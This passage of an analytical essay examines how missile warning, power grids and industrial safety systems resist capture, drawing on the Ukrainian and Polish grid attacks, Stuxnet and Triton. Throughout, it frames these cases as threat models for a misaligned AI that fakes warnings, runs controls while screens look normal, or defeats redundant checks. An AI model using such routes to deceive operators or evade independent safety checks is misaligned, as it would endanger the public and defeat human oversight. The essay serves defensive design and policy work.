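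The old system was not very distributed either. Hays points out that many of its most important sites cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, where one disaster or set of attacks could hit several at once. The system also depends on a few large satellites, which General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets." The Pentagon plans to spread missile warning across many more satellites in several orbits, some of them possibly commercial, so that an enemy would have to destroy far more satellites to disable US missile warning.

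Adding more satellites makes the warning network harder to disrupt but may make it easier to deceive. The military certifies its current warning satellites through a rigorous process meant to rule out errors and ambiguity, and a report from them alone might be enough to wake the president. Hays says the military is deploying newer networks faster than it can work out how to certify them, and asks how much weight a commander should give to lower-quality data from uncertified satellites.

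The new system also brings more data together on the ground. According to Hays, the software that processes warnings from the next generation of satellites is taking over more of the work of connecting networks. Many satellites feeding one program resemble Baran's mesh in orbit but a star on the ground, so sensors that work independently would be open to a common-mode failure in that program.

Suppose that satellites and radars each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely reporting an attack on any given day. Both would do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If one program processes both streams, and has a one-in-100,000 chance each day of making both show an attack, a double false alarm would come about once in 250 years, and the program would cause about 90 percent of them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the rule requiring sensors based on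 two physical principles needs a similar rule for software. The people who judge the warnings should receive the two streams by separate routes, at least in a form they can check against the combined picture.

Designers should deliberately choose which links to leave out of the new system rather than keep the old equipment for its obscurity. A warning network can send data to a headquarters without being connected in any way to the launch centers, and a launch center can have up-to-date computers without accepting remote software updates. These restrictions add expense and inconvenience, so modernization programs tend to weaken them.

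### What AI might do

Warning systems have used automation since the 1950s, when computers began to process radar data for American air defenses. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes today's systems as semi-automated and says AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Hays lists further proposals for AI to help tell missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, detect and route around jamming, defend networks from intruders, and suggest how an adversary might react to a decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025) adds two more possible uses, planning and predicting when equipment needs maintenance.

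Some of these uses could make the system safer. If AI gives a clearer warning a few minutes earlier, more people can take part in the decision and spend longer on it. Better recognition of reflected sunlight might have prevented the false alarm that Petrov faced. Predicting maintenance needs seems safe by comparison, but a program used on every missile could introduce the same fault into all of them.

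People disagree about how far AI has been integrated into nuclear systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI center, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* said nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as cybersecurity. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* said this integration was already underway.

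These judgments can mostly be reconciled, because it is hard to tell where the nuclear system ends. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communication systems, and many ordinary sensors, intelligence networks and planning tools feed into them. Shanahan thinks AI is almost certain to spread into these neighboring systems. A nuclear adviser might then unknowingly rely on an assessment that a language model helped write for some other purpose. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

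Hays also expects adversaries to exploit such systems, for instance with faked recordings of leaders or disinformation aimed at warning indicators. An error in one model could spread to others that use its output, and stress could worsen automation bias. He gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with a highly automated combat system, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its crew had minutes to decide and misread the system's output.

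AI's indirect influence on launch decisions matters more to the risk of AI takeover than launch authority, which no government has proposed giving to a machine. A misaligned AI in an intelligence network could not order a launch itself, but it might be able to make a war look imminent. Whether that would persuade the president to launch depends on how many of the president's other sources do not rely on the same model.

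### Rules on human control

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed in a non-binding statement "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." All five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made some commitment of this kind, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Russia told treaty members in 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements.

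Congress put a version of the principle into US law in December 2024. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, reproduced by AGORA, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President." The section does not ban any particular use of AI or set a penalty. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions.

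Congress considered a firmer rule in 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. The House committee's bill was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The full House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July (ExchangeMonitor, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft.

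A ban on machine launch decisions is worth having because a later government would find it hard to repeal in public, but it addresses the easiest part of the problem. The American commitment to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the president goes further, but what it requires is unclear. The Pentagon's definition of "in the loop" dates from 2012 and concerns an operator who selects and authorizes targets. It does not specify how much of an intelligence officer's summary a machine may write. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states lack a shared understanding of human control and related terms.

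Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He suggests that governments discuss automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, and that they abandon plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. Firebreaks would be software too, and would need protection from capture. Dropping prompt retaliation needs no new technology, but it requires leaders to trust that enough of their forces and command posts would survive an attack. A president may have 15 to 30 minutes to respond to a missile from another continent, and the officers who dismissed the 1979 warning took about six minutes to do so.

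## Power grids in Ukraine and Poland

Unlike nuclear command systems, power grids have a public record of captures, including investigators' accounts of what the intruders did and how the owners recovered. In Ukraine in 2015, intruders cut off about 225,000 customers by working through central control rooms. In 2025, intruders in Poland broke into at least 30 scattered wind and solar farms, but no customers lost power.

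A transmission grid carries electricity over long distances at high voltage, and distribution companies deliver it to homes and businesses. At substations, transformers change the voltage and circuit breakers connect or disconnect lines. Power companies run this equipment with industrial control systems, the computers and controllers that operate physical machinery. An operator in a control room can open a breaker 50 kilometers away, and so can anyone who takes over the operator's computer.

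### Three control rooms in 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders switched off substations at three Ukrainian distribution companies while workers watched, unable to stop them (Sobczak and Behr, *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, 2016). A U.S. government team later interviewed the staff. According to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. Several people outside the companies operated the breakers remotely, probably with credentials they had stolen beforehand.

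*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, counts at least 27 substations that went offline. The true number was probably higher, because one company's notice listed 30.

The intruders caused the outage by using the companies' control systems much as an operator would. Malicious software helped them get in and slowed the repairs, but it did not cause the outage. This was capture in the full sense, because the equipment could not distinguish the intruders' commands from the staff's.

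The three companies used three different control programs, but this gave them little protection against a common-mode failure. The intruders had apparently been inside for more than six months, long enough to learn all three programs. At all three companies, a few workstations could open breakers at many substations. E-ISAC and SANS think this degree of automation made the companies attractive targets.

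Once the power was off, the intruders disabled the equipment that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations. Neither they nor the operators could then control the affected substations remotely, so the intruders could do no more harm there, but the operators could not reclose the breakers from the control rooms. The intruders also erased some of the companies' computers, cut backup power to some company systems, and tied up a customer phone line with thousands of calls.

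### Switching the power back on by hand

According to CyOTE (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory, the companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations to restore power, which took six hours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* also gives six hours as the longest outage. One company restored power to its customers in about three hours.

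This is the clearest case of manual fallback defeating a capture, but the recovery depended on conditions that many modern systems lack. The substations still had breakers that people could operate by hand, and the companies still employed enough people who knew how. The intruders had done little damage to the heavy equipment, so crews only had to switch it back on.

The three companies took much longer to recover fully than to restore power. Two months later they were still operating under constraints, because the intruders had ruined some of the communication equipment at the substations. They had to run their systems with more people and less information.

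Manual fallback also works only up to a certain scale. In an invented example, a company has ten crews, and each needs an hour to reach and restore a substation. They can restore 30 substations in three hours, but 300 would take them 30 hours, which would be a more serious emergency in a Ukrainian winter. Real crews would start with hospitals and the largest substations. E-ISAC and SANS rated the actual outage as low in impact for the national grid because it affected a very small share of Ukraine's consumers.

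The same analysis suggests a way to reduce a control room's exposure while keeping the room. A company can restrict each workstation to one area, such as the breakers in the east or those in the west, so that someone who takes over one workstation gets only half the network. An intruder may bypass the workstations and send commands directly, so the substations also need to check where each command comes from. This applies what Torges calls containment within a single building.

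ICS-CERT advises companies to prepare for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process." It had human intruders in mind, but the advice applies equally to a control room run by a misaligned AI, because a crew can close a breaker by hand without knowing why the computer opened it. But such an AI might be harder to notice. The Ukrainian operators saw at once that someone else was controlling their screens, whereas an AI that normally runs the grid would be using the screens as it did every day.

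The American team worked mainly from interviews and could not review the technical evidence independently, but SANS staff saw some of that evidence, and it supported the companies' account. The U.S. government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

### The 2016 attack on a Kyiv substation

On 17 December 2016, intruders attacked Ukraine's national grid operator, this time using software to issue the commands. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls it the first grid attack in which malicious software produced the physical effect semi-autonomously. In 2015 several people had to operate the breakers, so the number of intruders limited how much they could switch off at once, and software removes much of that limit.

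The software opened every breaker at one transmission station north of Kyiv, according to a Wired article quoted on Election Law Blog. OT Security Notes' *Industroyer* (2026), a set of lecture notes, puts the loss at about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption. Losing a single station had that much effect because it was on the transmission grid, which feeds distribution substations like the ones the intruders had attacked the year before.

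Yet the outage lasted only an hour, compared with up to six in 2015, because the operators could switch the power back on. The attack had reached one station, and the breakers still worked. *Anatomy of an attack* finds the direct effects unimpressive next to what the software could have done.

Dragos, an industrial security company, later reexamined the attack and concluded that the intruders meant the blackout as a first step. They also used the software to try to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it, but this failed. Joe Slowik, the Dragos researcher behind the analysis, believes the attackers wanted wider outages and physical destruction, SecurityWeek reports. The failed attempt is well established, but Dragos inferred the motive from what the software contained.

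If Slowik is right, the quick recovery was partly luck. People who restore power by hand rely on protective relays to catch their mistakes and faults they cannot see. A manual fallback is therefore much safer if whoever controls the rest of the station cannot reach the protective equipment. Industrial plants keep their safety systems separate for the same reason.

Missiles and drones have since done far more harm to Ukraine's power supply than hackers. In December 2026, while Kyiv was again enduring long outages from Russian strikes, hackers defaced the website of the city's electricity distribution company, as Antoniuk reports in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (2026). An enemy that can bomb a substation has less need to take control of it. An AI without missiles or drones would not have that option, so the rarity of large grid hacks in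 this war is weak evidence of how hard they would be for an attacker with no other means.

### Thirty farms that kept generating

The attacks in Poland took place on 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. All the attacks were purely destructive, and CERT Polska compares them to arson.

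Each farm connects to the grid at a substation where nobody normally works. Distribution operators, which run the local grids, monitor and control the substations remotely. The intruders damaged the controllers that made this possible, so the operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

The plants kept generating power because generation does not depend on constant orders. Most industrial equipment stays in its last known state when communications fail, according to SecurityWeek's coverage of the attack. A wind turbine can therefore keep turning without instructions, unlike an Iranian missile crew, which had to decide what to do next when it lost contact with Tehran.

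CERT Polska says the intruders' access created a risk that they would interrupt generation at the farms, but judges that losing all 30 together would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) puts the capacity of the affected sites at about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5% of the country's supply, which averages about 40 megawatts for each of 30 sites. The intruders would have had to stop five average farms to match the loss from the single Kyiv substation in 2016.

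Politicians described the danger differently. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk. His digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the attackers had wanted a nationwide blackout, according to CircleID's *Why the Blackout Never Happened*. Another account quotes a senior minister saying Poland had come "very close" to one. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says 500,000 people could have lost electricity.

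CERT Polska's assessment deserves the most weight because the agency investigated the sites and drew on analyses of the grid. The British figure is also close to the number of customers who get heat from the large plant, so it may describe a threat to heating rather than electricity. The attackers could still have hoped for a blackout and overestimated the effect of attacking 30 farms. CERT Polska's assessment applies only to conditions at the time, and a grid already short of power might have withstood the attack less well.

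### What the farms had in common

The thirty farms each had a different owner, but they were similar enough for one method of intrusion to work at all of them. Every farm used the same make of device to guard its internet connection, and none of these devices required more than a password to log in. CERT Polska says the industry commonly reuses the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so a password stolen at one farm may have given access to others. It could not prove that this happened, because the intruders erased most of the records.

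The owners had left many substation devices on their default settings, including the default passwords. Most farms used one manufacturer's controllers and some used another's, but the intruders damaged both kinds. As with the three control programs in Ukraine, having different suppliers helped little when the rest of the setup was alike.

Changing the password on the local computer that displays the state of the substation did help. Where farms had done this, the intruders tried to get into the computers, failed, and left them undamaged. The comparison is small and unplanned, but the computers were otherwise similar across farms, so it is as close to an experiment as a real attack is likely to provide.

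Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* explains why such similarities are common. Small generating sites have thin profit margins, so their owners spend little on security. The sites need remote connections because nobody works there, and many are too small to fall under the security rules for large power stations. Building every site to the same plan saves money, but it lets an intruder repeat a successful attack at other sites.

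The damage also lasted longer than the attack. A Dragos manager told SecurityWeek that some devices could not be repaired on site. Because the sites were spread across the country, technicians had to take replacements to each one. A farm that keeps generating power can wait for replacements, which is one reason the absence of staff mattered so little on the day of the attack.

### The narrow links to the grid operators

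An intruder who moved from one farm into a grid operator's control room would have gained a much wider reach. But Polish operators typically require a farm's substation to exchange messages with their control systems over a serial link, a simple connection that carries readings and switching commands between two devices. CERT Polska says this makes it less likely that an intruder can use a compromised farm to attack the operator's network.

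The link does little more than let the operator read the farm's output and disconnect it from the grid. This keeps authority centralized without giving an intruder a general network connection from the farm through which to explore the operator's computers. In Ukraine in 2015, by contrast, intruders who started in the distribution companies' office networks found connections leading to the control rooms.

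Neither of CERT Polska's reports describes the intruders reaching an operator's control system, but CERT Polska does not claim that the serial links stopped a specific attempt. The intruders may not have tried very hard, since their behavior suggests that they wanted to destroy equipment quickly at as many sites as they could.

### Two heat and power plants

The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network on and off since at least spring 2025, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. They stole information and took an interest in the plant's industrial controls. By December they had accounts with authority over the organization's whole computer network.

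On 29 December they used that authority to send out a program that destroys data. They distributed it through the central system that the plant's administrators used to manage its computers, so the intruders did not have to break into each one. Security software detected the program altering files and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. A second attempt the same day also failed, and the heat supply was not interrupted.

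Central management helped the attackers here by letting them reach every computer from one place. The defense ran separately on each machine and blocked the program because of what it did, even though the order to run it came from an account with full authority. Torges wants soldiers, or machines with limited rights of refusal, to play roughly this role in an army.

Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland's Energy Grid Used a Wiper* reports that the wiper targeted office computers that would have helped with recovery after an outage, and would not have erased the systems that control the grid. CERT Polska found that a language model had probably written much of a different destructive program, which the intruders used at the manufacturing company. Nothing published suggests that AI directed the attack.

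CERT Polska revealed the attack on the second plant in August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. This plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At around 7 a.m. on 29 December, intruders stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and locked the staff out of them. The plant could no longer produce heat and electricity together. Its operators reset the controllers and restored their programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor power.

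The staff at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it already knew about other attacks. The operators had started repairs at about 7:30, while the intruders stayed in the network until after 10. It is encouraging that the operators recovered the turbine without knowing about the attack, but they were also fortunate, because the intruders could have interfered with the repairs.

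Resetting the controllers also wiped records that could have shown what had happened. The investigation took more than three months, and investigators had to reconstruct some steps of the intrusion. A plant in winter has good reason to restore the heat first, but its owners may then not learn how the intruder got in until much later.

The intruders had reached the heat plant from a wind farm. Both sites had equipment on a private mobile network that a distribution operator ran to communicate with scattered sites. The network's settings allowed any device to contact any other, so after gaining control of a router at the farm, the intruders could search the network, find the plant's equipment and enter the plant. The farm followed the operator's rules for its serial link, but the operator had set no rules for managing the router that carried the messages.

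In Baran's terms, the operator needed a star but had accidentally built something closer to a mesh, which the intruders could use to move between sites. A map would have shown only separate lines from the operator to the wind farm and the heat plant. CERT Polska recommends blocking connections between the devices and trusting a private mobile network no more than the internet, at least where the plant's owner does not control the network. This would sacrifice little resilience, because a wind farm does not need to exchange data with a heat plant, even when the operator's center is down.

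CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says that CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that took this route. It also says that this arrangement was common in Poland and, as far as CERT Polska knows, is widely used abroad. Distributed sites elsewhere may therefore be less separate than their owners believe.

### The dispute over who did it

Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which group they belonged to. The Slovak security company ESET and Dragos both pointed to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, or to a group that overlaps with it. ESET based this view on the destructive software and still held it with moderate confidence in June 2026, according to *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*.

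CERT Polska instead traced the servers and routers that the intruders had used. These largely matched those of a different group, which security companies call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The software somewhat resembled Sandworm's tools, but not enough for CERT Polska to tell who wrote it, and CERT Polska could not rule out that Sandworm took part. In July 2026 the United Kingdom and EU member states blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* lists Static Tundra and Berserk Bear among the other names for Centre 16. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* notes that Russia has repeatedly denied such attacks.

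The official attribution fits CERT Polska's evidence, though governments may also have unpublished intelligence. Dragos describes a single group that attacked central facilities in Ukraine and then moved on to the edges of the grid in Poland. If the FSB was responsible for the Polish attack, the difference in targets may reflect two organizations with different habits or opportunities rather than one group's change of strategy.

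### If small generators supplied half the power

The intruders in Ukraine broke into three companies and gained control of at least 27 substations, or about nine per company. Those in Poland had to break into each wind or solar farm separately, and gained one small generator each time. Shared passwords and settings made each additional farm easier to attack, but each added only about 40 megawatts. These attacks suggest that distribution limited the harm, largely because the farms were a small part of the supply. That protection may weaken as wind and solar power grow.

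Grid operators keep reserves to survive the sudden loss of a large power station. Suppose a country uses 24 gigawatts, about Poland's level if ThaiCERT's percentage is right, and its reserves can cover a sudden loss of 2 gigawatts. Suppose also that 300 farms of 40 megawatts each supply half of its power. The effect of an attack that shuts down farms then depends on how many of them share the passwords, settings or maintenance company that the intruder has compromised.

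| Groups of farms with nothing in common | Output of each group | If an intruder stops one whole group |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 300 | 12 GW | Loss is six times the reserve |
| Three groups of 100 | 4 GW | Loss is twice the reserve |
| Six groups of 50 | 2 GW | Reserve is just enough |
| Ten groups of 30 | 1.2 GW | Reserve is enough |

The number of farms is the same in every row. If all 300 are identical, they are in effect one very large power station with 300 poorly guarded entrances. Splitting them into ten unlike groups makes them safer than a few large stations would be. The reserve figure is invented, and the example assumes that a single intruder captures only one group. Dragos makes a similar point about Poland, where the intruders could have used their access to affect supply if they had known the sites better or reached many more of them at once.

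Losing contact with the farms would also matter more if they supplied half of the power instead of 5%. At 5%, an operator who cannot reach them can adjust other power stations to keep supply and demand in balance. At half, the operator may need to turn the farms down on a windy night as demand falls, and any that stayed in their last known state would go on producing power that nobody needed. Local controls that respond to the grid's frequency and voltage could prevent some of this without a message from the operator, provided the intruder had not altered them.

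A grid also needs steady voltage, as well as reserves of power, to stay stable. In April 2025, a blackout hit Spain and Portugal after the grid's voltage swung and then rose rapidly. PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, written before the full investigation, attributes the blackout to a shortage of the reserves that steady voltage and to mistakes in managing the grid. A group of farms could therefore destabilize the grid by disturbing its voltage, even if the group's output was within the limits in the table.

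A grid with many small generators can be safer than one with a few control points, but its operators would have to assess the risk of many farms failing at once. Exempting a site from security rules because it produces only 40 megawatts makes sense for an accident at one farm, but much less sense when the same contractor maintains 100 such farms with the same password. Regulators could add up the output of all the sites that one stolen account or one faulty setting could reach, and hold that group to the standard for a single power station of the same size.

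## Stuxnet, Triton and the independence of safety systems

In the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the operators could see someone else opening their breakers. An intruder can also leave the screens looking normal, in which case the staff need a separate check to detect the problem. Two attacks on industrial plants tested such checks. Stuxnet damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while the operators' displays showed nothing unusual. Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were meant to stop the plant if everything else failed.

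### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software built to damage the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges raised the proportion of the uranium that could sustain a chain reaction. A security company in Belarus found it in June 2010 while looking into a customer's faulty computers. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially acknowledged it.

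The control network at Natanz had no internet connection, which blocked any attack that needed a live link to the controllers. But people still carried files and equipment into the plant, and Stuxnet got in with them. Its makers could not count on controlling it once it was inside, so they had to decide in advance what it would do. They also couldn't recall it, and it spread to many computers that had nothing to do with Natanz.

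Inside the plant, Stuxnet made centrifuges run in ways that damaged them while showing the operators normal readings. The operators could not watch thousands of sealed machines directly, so they relied on the control system's readings. Any automatic protection that used the same readings would have received false data too.

### How much Stuxnet destroyed

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* They inferred from the replacements that the machines had broken, and called their assessment preliminary. This centrifuge model often broke even without sabotage. Zetter (2011) writes that Iran normally replaced up to 10% of its centrifuges a year, which would have been about 800 of the 8,700 then installed. Losing 1,000 within months far exceeded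 that rate, but ordinary wear probably accounts for some of the losses.

*A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, likewise says that nearly 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges became unusable. The Iranian government admitted only to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges."

It is less clear how long this delayed Iran. Some American officials put the setback at 18 months to two years. According to a report quoted in the Iran Times, Albright's organization, the Institute for Science and International Security, later concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium. The institute thought that destroying centrifuges this way might be harder than commonly believed.

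The loss could have been serious because, according to the same report, Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. It had already installed 9,000 and broken about 1,000 in routine operation, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Losing another 1,000 would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve. The estimates of delay conflict partly because a plant can keep accumulating uranium while it runs short of spare machines.

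Manual fallback, which let the Ukrainian crews close breakers by hand, would have helped little with this kind of damage, because a broken centrifuge has to be replaced.

### Cameras outside the centrifuge halls

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors Iran's nuclear program, had cameras outside the centrifuge rooms. Workers had to line up discarded centrifuges before removing them, so that inspectors could verify that no radioactive material was leaving inside. When the agency later reviewed the footage, its staff were stunned by how many machines the workers were replacing, Zetter writes.

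The cameras were useful, though nobody had installed them to catch malicious software, because they recorded physical objects and belonged to another organization, so false readings in the control room did not affect them. But they could show only that centrifuges were being replaced, not why, and only after the damage had happened.

The staff at Natanz had much the same evidence, since they were carrying out the broken machines, but that model broke so often that they had an innocent explanation. Workers at the Polish heat plant made a similar mistake in 2025 when they blamed their contractors. Even a check that cannot be faked may fail if the people who read it expect some faults.

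### Three processors and a vote

A chemical plant normally has two sets of controllers. One set runs the process from day to day. The other, the safety instrumented system, monitors conditions such as pressure and temperature, and stops the process if they become dangerous.

A safety system can fail by not stopping the plant in an emergency or by stopping it for no reason. A needless stop is expensive and can itself be hazardous. Adding a second unit makes one kind of failure less likely and the other more likely. If either unit can stop the plant, a fault in either one can cause a needless stop. If both must agree, a single unit that doesn't respond will prevent an emergency stop.

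Triple redundancy with voting reduces both risks. Three processors run the same program on the same readings, and the system follows any two that agree. The table assumes that each unit has a 1% chance of each kind of failure, an invented figure, and that units fail independently.

| Arrangement | Fails to stop the plant in an emergency | Stops the plant for no reason |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1% | 1% |
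| Two units, either can stop the plant | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two units, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three units, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three processors are enough here, rather than the four required in the Byzantine generals problem, because they only have to vote on readings they all share. Technicians can also replace a failed processor while the other two keep working.

Voting among three units protects well against worn-out parts, which seldom fail in two units at once, but much less well against shared faults. If only one failure in twenty affects all three units together, the chance of missing an emergency rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%, and most of that 0.08% comes from shared failures. A deliberate attack is likely to affect all three units because they are supposed to run the same program, and someone who can change that program in all three can make them all vote for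 the wrong answer.

### The Saudi plant's two shutdowns

In June 2017 a safety system halted the Saudi plant. The outage was mistakenly blamed on a mechanical glitch, according to an article reposted by InfoSec News. In August several more systems tripped and the plant stopped again. This time the owners called in investigators, who found the software now known as Triton. OT Security Notes (2026) describes it as the first known malware designed to attack safety systems.

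Engineers on duty in the control room that weekend saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor before the automatic shutdown, according to press text reposted in knak.jp's *PetroRabigh へのmalware TRITON による攻撃*.

Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the intruders were trying to reprogram the safety controllers, and that some controllers went into a safe state that stopped the process. Investigators from Mandiant, part of the security company FireEye, traced the shutdown to a comparison between the redundant processors. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) also says the shutdown began when a check of the controllers' code failed.

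So redundancy did help, though probably because the intruders made a mistake. The InfoSec News article says a flaw in their code exposed them. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* suggests they may have triggered the shutdown while learning how the system worked. FireEye, quoted in Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia*, had moderate confidence that the intruders stopped the plant inadvertently while developing the ability to cause physical damage. More careful intruders might have changed every copy in the same way and passed the comparison.

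The designers were right to make the controllers stop the plant when they could not validate their own code. That choice suits a petrochemical plant, which, unlike a power grid, is usually safest when it is not running. Even there, anyone who can make that validation fail can cause a costly disruption.

To cause an explosion, the intruders would have had to take control of two systems, disabling the safety system and making other equipment malfunction. But they had gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. An intruder can't turn the key over a network, but the switch only protects the controllers if staff remember to turn it back.

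The title of the Security Affairs article reflects an early theory that Iran was responsible. The U.S. government later blamed a Russian government research institute.

### Several copies or a separate check

A system is redundant if it has several copies of a part, so that it keeps working if one fails. A check on that system is independent if it has a different design, different people and accounts have access to it, and the main system cannot change its limits or switch it off. The processors in the Saudi plant were redundant, but they depended on the same program and workstation. The cameras at Natanz were independent of the centrifuge controls, although they were not meant as a safety system and could not stop anything.

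Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of capturing a plant's main controls and a 10% chance of capturing its safety system. If the two are independent, the chance of capturing both is 1%. If one stolen login opens both, the chance is close to 10%, and adding more processors to the safety system does not lower it.

A spring-loaded relief valve is about as independent as a safety check can be. It opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, and it has no program for anyone to alter. However, it cannot compare several readings, and someone has to test it by hand. Most plants need some safety functions too complicated for mechanical devices, so a sensible design uses both mechanical and programmable protection, with the simple mechanical devices guarding against the worst accidents.

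Safety systems tend to lose their independence from control systems because buying both from one supplier is cheaper and engineers like to see both on one screen.

### Running a plant cut off from its networks

Much of what a plant shares with the outside world is hard to see until someone disconnects it. *CI Fortify* (2026) is advice to infrastructure operators from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and its partners. It distinguishes physical separation, in which vital systems have their own infrastructure, from isolation, the ability to disconnect those systems and keep operating.

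Two networks that look separate may still share computers, data storage, backups, login services or a source of accurate time. A controller that checks passwords with an office server could lock out its operators when they cut the connection. Losing the shared backups would be worse, because the operators may need them to rebuild a damaged system. The agencies want operators to test isolating all vital systems together, because testing one at a time may miss these dependencies. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan.

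The target is to run essential services for three months with no connection to the internet or any other system, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. Few operators seem close to that. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The two figures measure slightly different things, because an isolated plant can still run on its own local automation. But the agencies say isolation is likely to trigger manual processes, and an operator who can sustain those for only two days would struggle to last three months.

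Demand for this protection is growing partly because of AI. In August 2026 U.S. agencies warned that attackers were using AI to help compromise industrial controllers in sectors such as water and energy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). Cutting the connection should stop a person or an AI attacking from outside, but it does not protect against an AI that the owner has installed inside the plant, which could misbehave without any connection, much as Stuxnet did.

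### Official advice on AI in control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives voluntary advice on AI inside the plant. Operational technology includes industrial control systems. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States and Australia, contributed to the document.

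The agencies' firmest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They accept AI for tasks such as predicting when a generator will need maintenance, but prefer that the plant send data out to the AI, so that the AI has no lasting connection back into the plant.

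They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should set thresholds in advance for switching back, such as a limit on how inaccurate the AI's output can become.

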